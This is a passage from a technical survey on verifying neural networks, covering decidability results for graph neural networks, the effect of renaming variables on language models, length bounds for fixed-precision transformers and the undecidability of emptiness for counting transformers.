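The graph for checking a long run is a binary tree. The root stores the first and last configurations of the run, where a configuration is the machine's state and tape at one moment. One child stores the two ends of the first half, the other stores those of the second half, and so on down to leaves that each store a single step. Every node checks that its children's halves fit together. A tree of depth h has 2ʰ leaves, so a network with about h rounds can check a run of 2ʰ steps. Each node needs at most three neighbours, its parent and two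 children.

### When the whole graph affects the output

Many graph networks classify the graph as a whole, for example to predict whether a molecule is toxic. After the last round, they add up all the nodes' lists and compute the output from the total. Deleting distant nodes can change the output, so the cutoff argument no longer works.

Sälzer and Lange proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network of this kind, whether some graph makes it output 0. They used *Post's correspondence problem*, a well-known undecidable problem about pairs of words. The task is to find a sequence of pairs for which the first words, joined together, spell the same text as the second words. Take these three pairs:

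| Pair | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution because both rows spell aabbaaabb. In the proof, a graph represents a proposed solution as two chains of nodes, one for each row, with one letter per node. Connections between the chains mark where each pair begins, and extra nodes help with the comparison. Each node computes an error from its own data and its neighbours', and this error is zero if the data fit the rules. The final sum is zero only if no node has an error, so the network outputs 0 exactly when the graph represents a real solution.

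One round of message passing is enough for this, because all the checks are local and the final sum combines them. For any fixed number of nodes, an algorithm can decide whether some graph gives the output 0, so there is no computable cutoff on the number of nodes.

Locality can also fail without a final sum. If the specification guarantees a node connected to all the others, that node can collect every error in one round. Sälzer and Lange note that verifying node-level properties is then undecidable too.

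### Which graph networks can be verified

Later results depend heavily on the network's arithmetic. Many networks use the function *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with 0. *Truncated ReLU* also replaces numbers above 1 with 1. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) proved in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* that truncation leaves only finitely many possible values at each layer if the weights are fractions and each node starts with a combination of finitely many colours.

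For example, suppose a node adds up its neighbours' values, each 0 or 1, and divides by 5. The result is a multiple of 1/5, and truncation leaves only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, with a larger denominator, so a node resembles a process with finitely many local states. The argument fails for irrational weights such as √2, which can produce infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

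The table shows whether an algorithm can always decide if a network accepts some node of some graph. PSPACE problems need only a polynomial amount of memory. Only the first row limits the number of neighbours.

| What each node adds up | Arithmetic and initial data | Decidable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most d neighbours | Exact fractions, ReLU or truncated ReLU | Yes, NEXP-complete | Sälzer |
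| All neighbours | Colours, truncated ReLU | Yes, PSPACE-complete | Benedikt and colleagues (2024) |
| All neighbours | Colours, ReLU | No | Benedikt and colleagues (2024) |
| Neighbours and whole graph, in the same layer | Colours, truncated ReLU | No | Benedikt and colleagues (2024) |
| All neighbours | Fixed number of bits | Yes, PSPACE-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Neighbours and whole graph | Fixed number of bits | Yes, NEXP-complete | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |

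The third row shows that a limit on distance is not enough by itself to make the problem decidable. Only nodes within L connections matter, but there can be any number of them, and with ordinary ReLU the sum of their values can grow without limit. The problem becomes decidable if information travels only one way along each connection.

In October 2026, Benedikt, Lu and colleagues settled a case between the second and fourth rows. *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* proves that the problem is decidable for truncated ReLU if each layer sums over either a node's neighbours or the whole graph, but not both. Many networks meet this condition because they sum over the whole graph only in the last layer. The networks for which Sälzer and Lange proved undecidability also have this structure, but they use ordinary ReLU and have arbitrary real numbers on their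 nodes.

The last row comes from *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025). The method sorts nodes into finitely many types by the values computed at them and counts the nodes of each type, much as one can count interchangeable processes in each local state. The arithmetic has a largest value, and a sum that reaches it stays there, so beyond some point extra nodes of a type make no difference. The proof assumes that multiplication gives the same result as repeated addition, which is true of some fixed-point arithmetic but not of floating-point arithmetic.

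Low-precision networks can still be useful. When Chernobrovkin and colleagues reduced their networks' precision to 8 bits, accuracy on protein-interaction data changed little, and it fell markedly only at 5 bits or fewer. But even when verification is decidable, it may be impractical for large networks. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) reports that methods for proving that small changes to a graph leave the classification unchanged work only for very small networks.

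Locality, like the symmetry between agents, is exact and comes from the architecture. It also restricts what the network can learn. A task such as finding shortest paths can depend on distant nodes, so the number of rounds has to grow with the graph, and the cutoff grows too.

### Why a language model need not treat two names alike

Data independence is different, because the usual architecture of a language model does not guarantee it. A transformer first replaces each *token*, a word or part of a word, with its own list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Training adjusts each embedding according to the contexts in which its token appears. A variable called "count" usually holds a number and one called "name" usually holds text, so training can make their embeddings differ in ways that affect the model's answer.

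This often helps, because programmers choose informative names. But consistently renaming a variable in a program changes the network's input without changing what the program does, and the architecture does not guarantee that the network's output will stay the same.

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied whether training can produce this symmetry. They generate examples from templates with placeholders, such as these two:

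- "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)" has the label +1.
- "α = 1; β = −1; print(β)" has the label −1.

Each training example fills in the placeholders with two different variable names. The test uses names that never appeared in training, so the network can succeed only by using the relations between the names.

They proved that fully connected networks, an older and simpler architecture, fail at such tasks however much data they receive. In the simplest task, the network must output +1 for two equal symbols and −1 for two different ones. Suppose C and D never appear in training. The network has one input for "C in second place" and another for "D in second place", and both are zero in every training example, so exchanging them would not affect training. The outputs for CC and CD therefore have the same probability distribution over the random choice of starting weights, and the network cannot reliably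 give +1 for one and −1 for the other.

Transformers can succeed because their attention mechanism compares the tokens in the input with each other. The pattern of which positions contain the same symbol does not change when we rename the symbols. For a trained transformer f̂ and an input x that matches a template with label y, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

|f̂(x) − y| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

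Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a small permitted probability of failure, and C is a constant that depends on the task and the model. The number ρ, which measures how varied the names are, is 1 divided by the highest probability that any particular name appears in an example. If each example uses two names drawn evenly from 100, that probability is 2/100 and ρ is 50. Halving the second term would take four times as many names.

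The theorem covers an idealised transformer with one layer of unlimited width, in which only the final weights change during training. Even in this setting, the bound on the error approaches zero as the amount of data grows but never reaches zero. This is enough to classify new examples reliably, since an error below 1 still gives the right sign. But a data-independence cutoff requires exact symmetry, because its proof has to match every step of a run. If renaming had a 99.9% chance of leaving each step unchanged, independently of the others, it would have only about a 37% chance of leaving a 1,000-step run unchanged.

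Tasks that require the model to output a new symbol are harder. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy a symbol absent from the training data. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, the part of the network that makes the comparisons, fixes this by making it easier to pass a token's embedding through unchanged. A second number makes it easier to detect equal symbols. These changes make the symmetry easier to learn but do not enforce it, and in their experiments they reduced the data needed for reasoning tasks by about a factor of ten.

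### Building the symmetry into the architecture

Only some tokens can be renamed harmlessly. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) divides the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, such as the variables in a program or formula, and tokens with a fixed meaning, such as "print" or "+". The paper presents a transformer designed to be symmetric under exchanges of the interchangeable tokens, so that exchanging them in the input exchanges them in the same way in the output and changes nothing else.

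*Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) changes only the embeddings. Each interchangeable token's embedding combines a shared part, which represents the tokens' common role, with a random part, which lets the model tell them apart. The model can then no longer learn a particular meaning for one name. On logic problems and a copying task, this worked better with new symbols than the usual remedy of adding renamed copies of the training examples. The symmetry is not exact because the random parts differ between tokens, so the paper also introduces a measure of how closely a model follows it.

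A simple way to make the symmetry exact is to rename the symbols in order of appearance, as v1, v2 and so on, before the network reads them, and to restore the original names in the output. Inputs that differ only in their names then become identical, so the symmetry holds whatever the weights are. But this works only where a program can identify the interchangeable symbols, as it can in formal languages. In ordinary text, "Rose" may be a person or a flower, and replacing it with v1 removes information that the model may need.

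### How renaming affects current language models

Recent experiments on computer code suggest that language models have learned part of this symmetry. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activity reveals a variable's role, such as counting the steps of a loop. It uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on that activity. The probe's score is how often it ranks a variable that has the role above one that doesn't, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

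When the researchers gave the variables neutral names, the probe's score fell by only 0.006 to 0.017, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The score of a classifier that used only the names fell from 0.602 to 0.492, so the new names carried no information about the role. Most of what the probe detected must therefore have come from the rest of the code. But that code still contained its comments and the original names of other variables, and the test measured the model's internal activity rather than its answers.

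*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that models sometimes reach different conclusions about a program after a renaming that doesn't change its behaviour. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), misleading names led models to make more high-confidence errors. The researchers traced these errors to the renamed variables rather than to difficulty with the program's structure.

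These findings are compatible with the small effect on the probe. A neutral name only removes a clue, which the model can often recover from the surrounding code, while a misleading name supplies a false one. But data independence requires the answer to stay the same under every consistent renaming, including misleading ones, so one changed answer shows that a model lacks it. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence that a model has it, since a test can try only some of the possible names.

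## Length bounds for fixed-precision transformers

Tests can also cover inputs only up to some length, but the architecture and number format can provide a guarantee for longer inputs, whatever weights training produces. A *length bound* for a class of models is an input length such that any two models in the class that agree on all inputs up to that length agree on all inputs. It has the same role as a cutoff, with input length as the size parameter. If a trained network and a target model that behaves as intended are both in the class, finitely many comparisons can establish that the network is correct at every length.

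### Length bounds for finite automata

A *finite automaton* reads a string one letter at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. Its current state and the next letter determine its next state, and it accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) proves that if two automata with at most c states each accept different sets of strings, they differ on some string of at most 2c − 2 letters.

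To see why, we can pool the states of both automata, at most 2c in total, and sort them into groups. At stage k, two states share a group if every string of up to k letters is either accepted from both or rejected from both. Stage 0 has two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. Each later stage splits at least one group until a stage splits none, and after that no group splits again. There can be at most 2c groups, so the last split happens by stage 2c − 2. If the two start states still share a group at that point, no string of any length separates the automata.

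For c = 5 the bound is 8, and there are 511 binary strings of up to 8 letters. For c = 20 it is 38, which gives about 550 billion strings.

The same length matters for learning. If two automata agree on every training string, no learner can tell from the data which is the target. Chen and colleagues show that a learner who always picks the simplest candidate consistent with the data doesn't need longer training strings than the best possible learner.

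A fixed-precision transformer is also in effect a finite automaton, but it can have so many states that the bound 2c − 2 is too large to be useful. A much smaller bound follows from how attention works with rounded numbers.

### Attention with rounded numbers

A transformer processes a text in layers, and each layer contains one or more attention heads. At every position, a head computes three short lists of numbers, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the current position's query with the key of each earlier position to get a score, and turns the scores Sⱼ into weights that add up to 1:

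weight of position j = exp(Sⱼ) / (sum of exp(Sₖ) over all earlier positions k)

The head outputs the average of the earlier values, using these weights. If 20 earlier positions have equal scores and all others have negligible ones, each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/20.

In a fixed-precision transformer, every number belongs to the same finite set, whatever the length of the input. If the smallest positive number in the set is 1/8, an attention weight of 1/20 may round to 0, and the head's output is then also 0. A head can therefore count matching positions only up to a fixed limit.

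This seems to rule out even simple questions such as "has an a appeared earlier?", because the answer would vanish once there were too many a's. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, show how a second layer repairs the error. The table follows their example, in which a head can attend to only one matching position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
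|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | a | b | a |
| First head: is there an earlier a? | no | yes | yes | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |
| Mark each a where the first head gives "yes" | – | – | marked | – | – |
| Second head: is there an earlier marked position? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Does either head give "yes"? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first head fails once there are too many a's, but that failure also stops it from creating more marks. The number of marks therefore stays within the second head's limit, and the combined answer is right at every length.

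### Automata that never return to a state

Li and Cotterell proved that fixed-precision transformers of this kind can recognise exactly the languages (sets of strings) definable in a temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". *Partially ordered* automata, which can stay in a state for many letters but never return to it after leaving, recognise the same languages.

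This is because each head attends only to earlier positions, and later text cannot change what the network computed there. The head can therefore use only counts of earlier positions with particular keys and values, up to a fixed limit. A new letter can raise some of these counts but never lower any.

A partially ordered automaton can check that an a appears with a b somewhere after it, but not that a string consists of ab repeated any number of times, because it would have to alternate between a state for reading a and a state for reading b. More generally, Li and Cotterell show that fixed-precision transformers cannot check whether brackets balance, even with a fixed limit on nesting depth.

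In experiments, transformers trained on a range of languages and tested on longer strings reached 100% accuracy on every language within the class. On languages outside it, they made errors at longer lengths, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

### Agreement up to length C

In October 2026, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn used this structure to prove an explicit length bound in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. They compare a *student*, the network that learns, with a *teacher*, a network that computes the target function. Both produce an output at every position of the input.

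The proof builds a single automaton that enters a permanent disagreement state as soon as the two networks' outputs differ. This automaton is also partially ordered, and its *height* is the largest number of times it can change state during a run. If C is at least the height and the two networks agree on all strings of up to C letters, they agree on all strings.

To prove this, suppose the networks disagree, and take a shortest string that leads to a state where they do. Every letter changes the automaton's state, because we could delete any letter that did not and get a shorter string with the same result. The string's length is therefore at most the automaton's height, which is at most C. Like a size-reducing simulation, the proof turns a large failure into a smaller one, but it deletes letters instead of processes.

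For example, suppose the teacher outputs 1 once it has read an initial a and a later b, while the student also requires another a after that b. On aaaab, only the teacher outputs 1. The second, third and fourth a's do not change the automaton's state, so the networks' outputs still differ when those are deleted to leave ab.

### Two formulas for C

Henry and colleagues bound the height in two ways, and C is the smaller of the two results:

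C₀ = r(Lₛ Dₛ |F|^(hₛ + 1) + Lₜ Dₜ |F|^(hₜ + 1)) + 1

C₁ = (r Lₛ + |Σ|)! / ((r Lₛ)! × |Σ|!)

The subscripts s and t refer to the student and the teacher, and the teacher can have at most as many layers as the student. L is the number of layers, D is the width of the network (how many numbers it stores at each position), and h is the width of each head. |F| is the number of values the number format allows, |Σ| is the size of the alphabet, and r is the point at which the counts stop increasing. None of these depends on the weights, so the bound holds for every network of the given shape.

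To derive C₀, the proof tracks the counts that can affect attention. Each layer and head has one count for every combination of a key and a possible entry in the value list. One network has L × D × |F|^(h + 1) such counts, and each can rise at most r times. C₀ is the maximum total number of rises across both networks, plus one for the step into the disagreement state.

C₁ instead depends on how deeply the relevant facts about the past are nested. For example, "there are at least three a's" means there is an a, with an a before it, and another a before that. Each layer adds at most r levels of nesting, so a network's outputs depend on facts nested at most rL deep. C₁ limits how often these facts can change as the string grows, however wide the network is.

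For illustration, suppose both networks have two layers, a width of 4 and four heads, so each head has a width of 1. Let the number format have 16 values, and let r be 8.

| Alphabet | C₀ | C₁ | Length bound C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 32,769 | 153 | 153 |
| 26 letters | 32,769 | 166,509,721,602 | 32,769 |

Each of these networks has 2,048 counts that run from 0 to 8, so it could have up to 9²⁰⁴⁸ states, a number with almost 2,000 digits. The bound for general automata would be about that large. The absence of loops reduces the bound to 32,769, because the counts in each network can rise at most 16,384 times in total.

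But exhaustive testing is impossible even with a bound of 153, since there are about 2 × 10⁴⁶ binary strings of up to 153 letters.

### Why the bound can be exponential

Some of this size is unavoidable. Henry and colleagues construct a pair of two-layer networks that read strings of a single repeated letter. One network uses a head to check whether there is an earlier position, but the head fails when there are more than k earlier positions, so the network outputs 1 only at positions 2 to k + 1. The other network corrects this failure in its second layer and outputs 1 at every position from 2 onward. The two first disagree at position k + 2.

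The number format in this construction needs about 4k values, so any general length bound must grow at least in proportion to |F|. A format with p bits has up to 2ᵖ values, so this growth is exponential in p. Henry and colleagues also show that the bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers. With a fixed number format and width, a network of 2m layers can output 1 at position m and 0 everywhere else, so the shortest string that distinguishes it from a network that always outputs 0 has m letters.

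Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues had already proved exponential upper and lower bounds for fixed-precision transformers in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026). Their example for the lower bound is a one-layer transformer of precision p that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2ᵖ a's. On every string shorter than 2ᵖ, it gives the same answer as a network that always rejects. For p = 16, the shortest string it accepts has 65,536 letters, and for p = 32 it has more than four billion.

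The upper bound uses a small-model theorem for strings. Yang and colleagues translate each of the two transformers into a formula of the temporal logic, which may be exponentially larger than the transformer. They then combine the two formulas into one that is true of a string exactly when one transformer accepts it and the other rejects it. Every satisfiable formula of this logic is true of some string whose length is polynomial in the size of the formula. The shortest string on which the transformers disagree, if there is one, therefore has length at most exponential in their precision, width and depth.

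These results require rounding inside attention as well as outside it. Without rounding inside attention, transformers can compare arbitrarily large counts, and no computable length bound exists.

### Testing random strings

Since nobody can check every string up to length C, Henry and colleagues also ask what follows from agreement on most strings. Suppose we draw strings uniformly from all strings of at most K letters. In any state the disagreement automaton can leave, at least one letter moves it forward, so a random letter does so with probability at least 1/|Σ|. After enough letters, the automaton has probably reached a state it can never leave, so the networks either have already disagreed or never will.

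If the networks disagree on at most a fraction ε of these strings, they disagree on less than 3ε of strings drawn in the same way with any larger maximum length, provided that

K ≥ |Σ|(C + log(1/ε) + √(log²(1/ε) + 2C log(1/ε)))

If the alphabet has two letters, C = 153 and ε = 0.01, then K must be at least 391. An error rate of 1% on strings of up to 391 letters then guarantees an error rate below 3% for every larger maximum length. The guarantee applies to random strings, so the networks may still disagree on particular long strings that matter to a user.

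Henry and colleagues estimate how many training examples a learner needs by studying an idealised method called *Guess & Check*, which draws random weights until the network fits all the examples. Its error on longer inputs is at most a constant divided by N × a(K). N is the number of examples, and a(K) is the probability that at least C of K random letters move the automaton forward, if each does so with probability 1/|Σ|. The constant depends on the sizes of the networks.

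Length can matter much more than the number of examples. With two letters and C = 10, a(10) is 1/1,024 and a(20) is about 0.59, so doubling the string length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of examples needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. Beyond that, extra length has little effect because a(K) cannot exceed 1. Henry and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form on the error for certain families of targets, so this trade-off does not come only from a loose proof.

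### Approximate bounds for one and two layers

Exact agreement is a strict requirement for networks that output numbers. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) study approximate agreement instead. They look for a length N such that if two models differ by at most ε on every input of up to N tokens, they differ by at most a constant times ε on inputs of any length.

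They study *limit transformers*, an idealised version that can read inputs of any length. For models with one layer and finite precision, N is at most of the order of the larger of two quantities:

2^(p/γ)  and  M²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the precision in bits, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and M measures the size of the model's weights. The model may use information about position only if it repeats every Δ positions or applies only to roughly the last τ positions. Above length 2^(p/γ), rounding sets all attention weights to zero except those of the highest-scoring tokens, so the head takes a plain average of those tokens. Halving the permitted error multiplies the other quantity by 4, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64.

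The proof replaces a long string with a short one in which the tokens that receive attention appear in nearly the same proportions. For example, if a head averages over a million tokens and 30% of them are a's, its output is nearly the same on a much shorter string with 30% a's. The same short string works for both models, so if they nearly agree on it, they also nearly agree on the long string.

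For two layers, Izzo and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and allow no position information in the second layer. They build the short string by keeping randomly chosen stretches of the long one, which preserves local patterns as well as proportions. N is a power of 1/ε, with an exponent of at least 3, and can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

In experiments with one- and two-layer transformers, the error levelled off as the test strings grew longer, and at a lower value when the training strings were longer. This is consistent with an approximate bound. But a small numerical error can change a yes-or-no answer when the correct value is close to the decision threshold, so approximate bounds do not guarantee the same decisions at every length. Yang and colleagues note that the two-layer result does not contradict the absence of computable bounds for transformers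 that count, because the model it uses excludes the abrupt changes in output that counting programs appear to need.

### Experiments with ordinary training

Henry and colleagues tested their predictions on transformers trained in the usual way with 32-bit numbers. They used three families of tasks, each with a number k that sets the difficulty:

- *Alternating blocks:* has the string started with a and contained at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's? The main tests used k from 4 to 7.
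- *Complete alphabet:* have all k letters appeared? They used k = 10, 12, 15 and 20.
- *Induction heads:* which letters have already followed an earlier occurrence of the current letter? They used alphabets of 5 to 8 letters.

They ran each configuration with ten random seeds, kept only the runs with perfect accuracy on the training data, and tested those on strings five times as long as the training strings. Harder tasks, which need larger teachers, required both longer training strings and more examples. Longer strings could also greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

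For example, in the complete-alphabet task with 15 letters, a random string of length 15 has only about a three-in-a-million chance of containing every letter, so almost no training strings of that length would be positive examples. At length 50, about 60% of random strings contain the whole alphabet.

The student's size had relatively little effect, although it appears in the bounds. Henry and colleagues conclude that the theory may be too pessimistic about large networks.

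These results include only runs in which the student fitted all its training data. This matches the theory's assumption but leaves out failed training, such as that of students with fewer than k − 1 layers, which never fitted the alternating-block data perfectly. The experiments also compared only the sign of each output, because exact equality between 32-bit outputs is unrealistic. Within these limits, they support the predicted relation between length and number of examples, but they do not test the value of C or show that any trained network is correct at every length.

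### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes a target that a fixed-precision transformer can compute. This assumption is reasonable for detecting an alternating pattern, but nobody has such a target for writing a good summary or a correct program.

The same proof also works for some requirements on a single network, with no teacher. Suppose the network must never produce a certain output value. An automaton can record whether the network has done so, just as it records a disagreement, so the shortest violation has at most r L D |F|^(h + 1) + 1 letters, which is 16,385 in the illustrative example. This bound is a cutoff for a safety property, and it holds for any weights.

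The networks in the theorem have no *positional encodings*, the extra inputs or adjustments that most language models use to represent each token's position. Henry and colleagues extend the result to heads that see only the last W positions, which gives the network some information about order. The automaton must then also remember recent letters, so only C₀ applies, and it grows by a factor of WL + 1. With a window of four positions, two layers and two letters, C₀ is nine times as large, and the guaranteed chance of progress falls from 1/2 per letter to 1/512 per block of nine letters. Henry and colleagues expect encodings that favour nearby tokens to have a similar effect, but consider rotary encodings, another common kind, harder to analyse.

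The theorem also assumes that the order of addition does not affect the rounded sum in attention, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee.

Trained transformers may not stay within the class either. Henry and colleagues cite evidence that transformers can generalise to longer inputs on tasks that no fixed-precision transformer can perform at every length, such as determining which of two letters is more common or recognising balanced brackets of limited depth. The bracket evidence seems to conflict with the failures that Li and Cotterell observed on languages outside the class. But a transformer that succeeds at several times its training length may still fail on longer inputs. Yang and colleagues describe experiments in which networks generalised from 50 tokens to 150, or from 40 to 500, and note that performance always degrades at long enough lengths.

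The most immediate obstacle is the size of the constants. With 16-bit numbers and heads of width 64, the factor |F|^(h + 1) in C₀ is roughly 10³¹³, far more than the length of any text. Henry and colleagues ask whether strong *quantization*, which stores numbers with very few bits, could give realistic bounds. A format with only 16 values still gives a factor of about 2 × 10⁷⁸ at the same width. C₁ is more promising for small alphabets. With r = 8, as in the earlier example, and 12 layers, it is 4,753 for two letters, but it has about 300 digits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

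## Transformers that count have no computable length bound

The length bounds for fixed-precision transformers depend on rounding inside attention, which stops a head from counting beyond a fixed limit. Yang and colleagues also study transformers that compute the attention average exactly and round only the result. The exact computation needs a number of bits that grows logarithmically with input length, but it lets a head compare counts over the whole input.

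Suppose a head averages +1 for each a and −1 for each b. With 500 a's and 501 b's, the average is −1/1,001. These transformers always round down, so if the number format has steps of 1/8, the output is −1/8. With equal numbers of a's and b's, the output is 0. One extra b therefore changes the output, however long the input is. No algorithm can compute a length bound from the size of such a transformer, even when it has only two layers.

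### Programs that count

As Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, explain, a head that spreads its attention evenly over positions can naturally simulate counting. Their work led to *C-RASP*, a small programming language. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, each of which is true or false at every position in a string. A line can do three things:

- test which letter is at the current position;
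- combine earlier lines using "and", "or" and "not";
- add or subtract counts, possibly multiplied by fixed whole numbers, and compare the result with a constant.

Each count covers the positions from the start of the string to the current one. The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the last position.

The following program, adapted from an example by Yang and colleagues, checks whether brackets balance and are never nested more than two deep. The letter a stands for an opening bracket, b for a closing one, and # for "the number of".

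1. InRange: #a − #b is 0, 1 or 2.
2. Always: #(positions where InRange is false) = 0.
3. Accept: Always is true, and #a = #b.

On aabb, the difference #a − #b is 1, 2, 1 and then 0, so the program accepts. On abba, it is 1, 0, −1 and then 0. The counts are equal at the end, but the difference is out of range at the third position, so the program rejects.

The second line counts the positions that meet a condition which depends on other counts, so the program has depth two. Transformers that round only outside attention recognise exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs, and the number of layers corresponds to the program's depth. No fixed-precision transformer can check these brackets at every length.

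### Length bounds and deciding equivalence

An earlier theorem by Xinting Huang and colleagues guarantees that an idealised learner eventually generalises to all lengths on any task that C-RASP can express. The theorem does not specify how long the training strings must be.

Chen and colleagues explain why this gap can be impossible to close. A length bound always exists, because there are only finitely many pairs of programs up to any given size. Each pair that ever disagrees has a shortest string on which it does, and the length of the longest of these strings is a bound. But Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute a bound from the size limit exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two programs in the class agree on every input. As with cutoffs, one direction is simple, because a computable bound leaves only finitely many strings to check.

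Conversely, suppose we can decide whether two programs always agree. We can then list all pairs up to the given size, discard those that always agree, and search for the shortest input on which each remaining pair disagrees. Every search ends because such an input exists.

A computable bound also lets a learner determine when to stop. A learner who knows a limit on the target's size can collect all the examples up to the bound and then give an answer certain to be correct. Without such a bound, no general method can confirm that the learner has found the right program, even when it has. Chen and colleagues show that this happens with context-free grammars, the rewriting rules commonly used to define the syntax of programming languages.

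For C-RASP, the question reduces to *emptiness*, the problem of deciding whether a program rejects every string. Two programs P and Q always agree exactly when the program "P or Q, but not both" accepts nothing. Conversely, P accepts nothing exactly when it always agrees with a program that rejects everything.

### Turning equations into strings

Yang and colleagues use *Hilbert's tenth problem* to prove that emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP. The problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists.

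Take the equation xy = x + y + 1, with variables that can be 0 or any positive whole number. We can split it into four simpler equations by introducing new variables:

- x · y = z
- x + y = s
- u = 1
- s + u = z

One solution is x = 2 and y = 3, which gives s = 5, u = 1 and z = 6. Any polynomial equation can be split into equations of these three kinds: a constant, a sum or a product.

The proof represents each simple equation as a set of strings, in which each variable's value is the number of times its letter appears. For u = 1, the only string is u. For x + y = s, the strings contain only x's, y's and s's, with #x + #y = #s, as in xxyyysssss.

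Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP cannot multiply one count by another. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that a C-RASP program whose answer does not depend on the order of the letters can express only facts about remainders and linear relations between the letters' counts. The encoding of multiplication therefore has to use the order.

Yang and colleagues do this with two helper letters, written here as Y and Z. The string starts with the x's, followed by one block for each y. Each block contains as many z's as there are x's, then a y, then the same number of Z's, then a Y. For x = 2 and y = 3, the string is

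xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces. It contains two x's, three y's and six z's, as it should.

The program cannot count the z's in one block directly, because every count starts at the beginning of the string. The Z's solve this problem by cancelling the z's from earlier blocks. The program makes five checks:

1. All the x's come first.
2. The letters y and Y alternate, starting with y and ending with Y.
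3. A z appears only where #y = #Y, and a Z only where #y = #Y + 1.
4. At every y, #z − #Z = #x.
5. At every Y, and at the end of the string, #z = #Z.

| Position | #x | #z | #Z | #z − #Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second y | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second Y | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third y | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Third Y | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the third block had three z's, the difference at the third y would be 3 instead of 2, and the program would reject the string.

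### Joining the equations

The last step joins the four strings, with a dollar sign between each pair:

xxzzyZZYzzyZZYzzyZZY$xxyyysssss$u$sssssuzzzzzz

To check the third equation, for instance, the program counts only letters that have exactly two dollar signs before them. It also requires each variable to appear the same number of times in every section whose equation contains it. Otherwise z could be 6 in the first equation and 7 in the last.

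The combined program accepts some string exactly when the original equation has a solution. An algorithm can build this program from any polynomial equation, so an algorithm for emptiness would solve Hilbert's tenth problem. Emptiness is therefore undecidable, and C-RASP has no computable length bound.

The direct version of the program nests counts three deep, but Yang and colleagues show how to reduce any program to depth two without changing whether it accepts any input at all. In the new program's input, each letter carries marks that record whether certain inner lines are true at that position. The program checks that the marks are correct, then counts them instead of recomputing those lines. The result therefore holds even for transformers with two layers.

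The joined string above has 46 characters. The equation's only other solution, x = 3 and y = 2, gives a string of 45 characters, the shortest the program accepts. On strings of up to 44 characters, the program behaves exactly like one that always rejects.

Other short equations lead to much longer strings. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y greater than 0 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. In a program for this equation, the section that computes x² alone would have more than 6 × 10¹⁸ characters. For any computable formula that gives a length for each program size, some pair of programs agrees on every string up to that length and disagrees on a longer one.

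### Why some smaller classes have bounds

Chen and colleagues proved computable bounds for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program that read strings of zeros and ones. Programs of the first kind have one layer and make a single comparison between the number of ones, the length of the string and a constant. If no number in the program is larger than T, the length bound grows at most in proportion to T². Such a program cannot check the order of the letters, and the multiplication string requires that check.

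Programs of the second kind have two layers. The first layer runs K tests at each position, each checking whether the proportion of ones so far is above some fixed fraction. The second layer compares a weighted count of the successful tests with a multiple of the string's length. The bound is at most T raised to a power proportional to K.

These two-layer programs have no constant terms, so they cannot directly express a condition such as #a − #b ≤ 2. In a long string, a difference of 2 and a difference of 3 both make the proportion of a's just over one half, so tests of fixed fractions cannot distinguish them. Yang and colleagues prove that these programs cannot recognise balanced brackets of limited depth.

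Encoding equations requires an abrupt change between an average of 0 and an average of −1/n, however large n is. The two-layer model of Izzo and colleagues excludes such a change.

### Emptiness for other kinds of attention

Emptiness is also undecidable for several other kinds of transformer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) covers *encoders*, in which every position can attend to the whole input. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) covers heads that each select a single position. The table compares these results with those on counting. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

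| What a head computes | Information about position | Can an algorithm decide emptiness? | Source |
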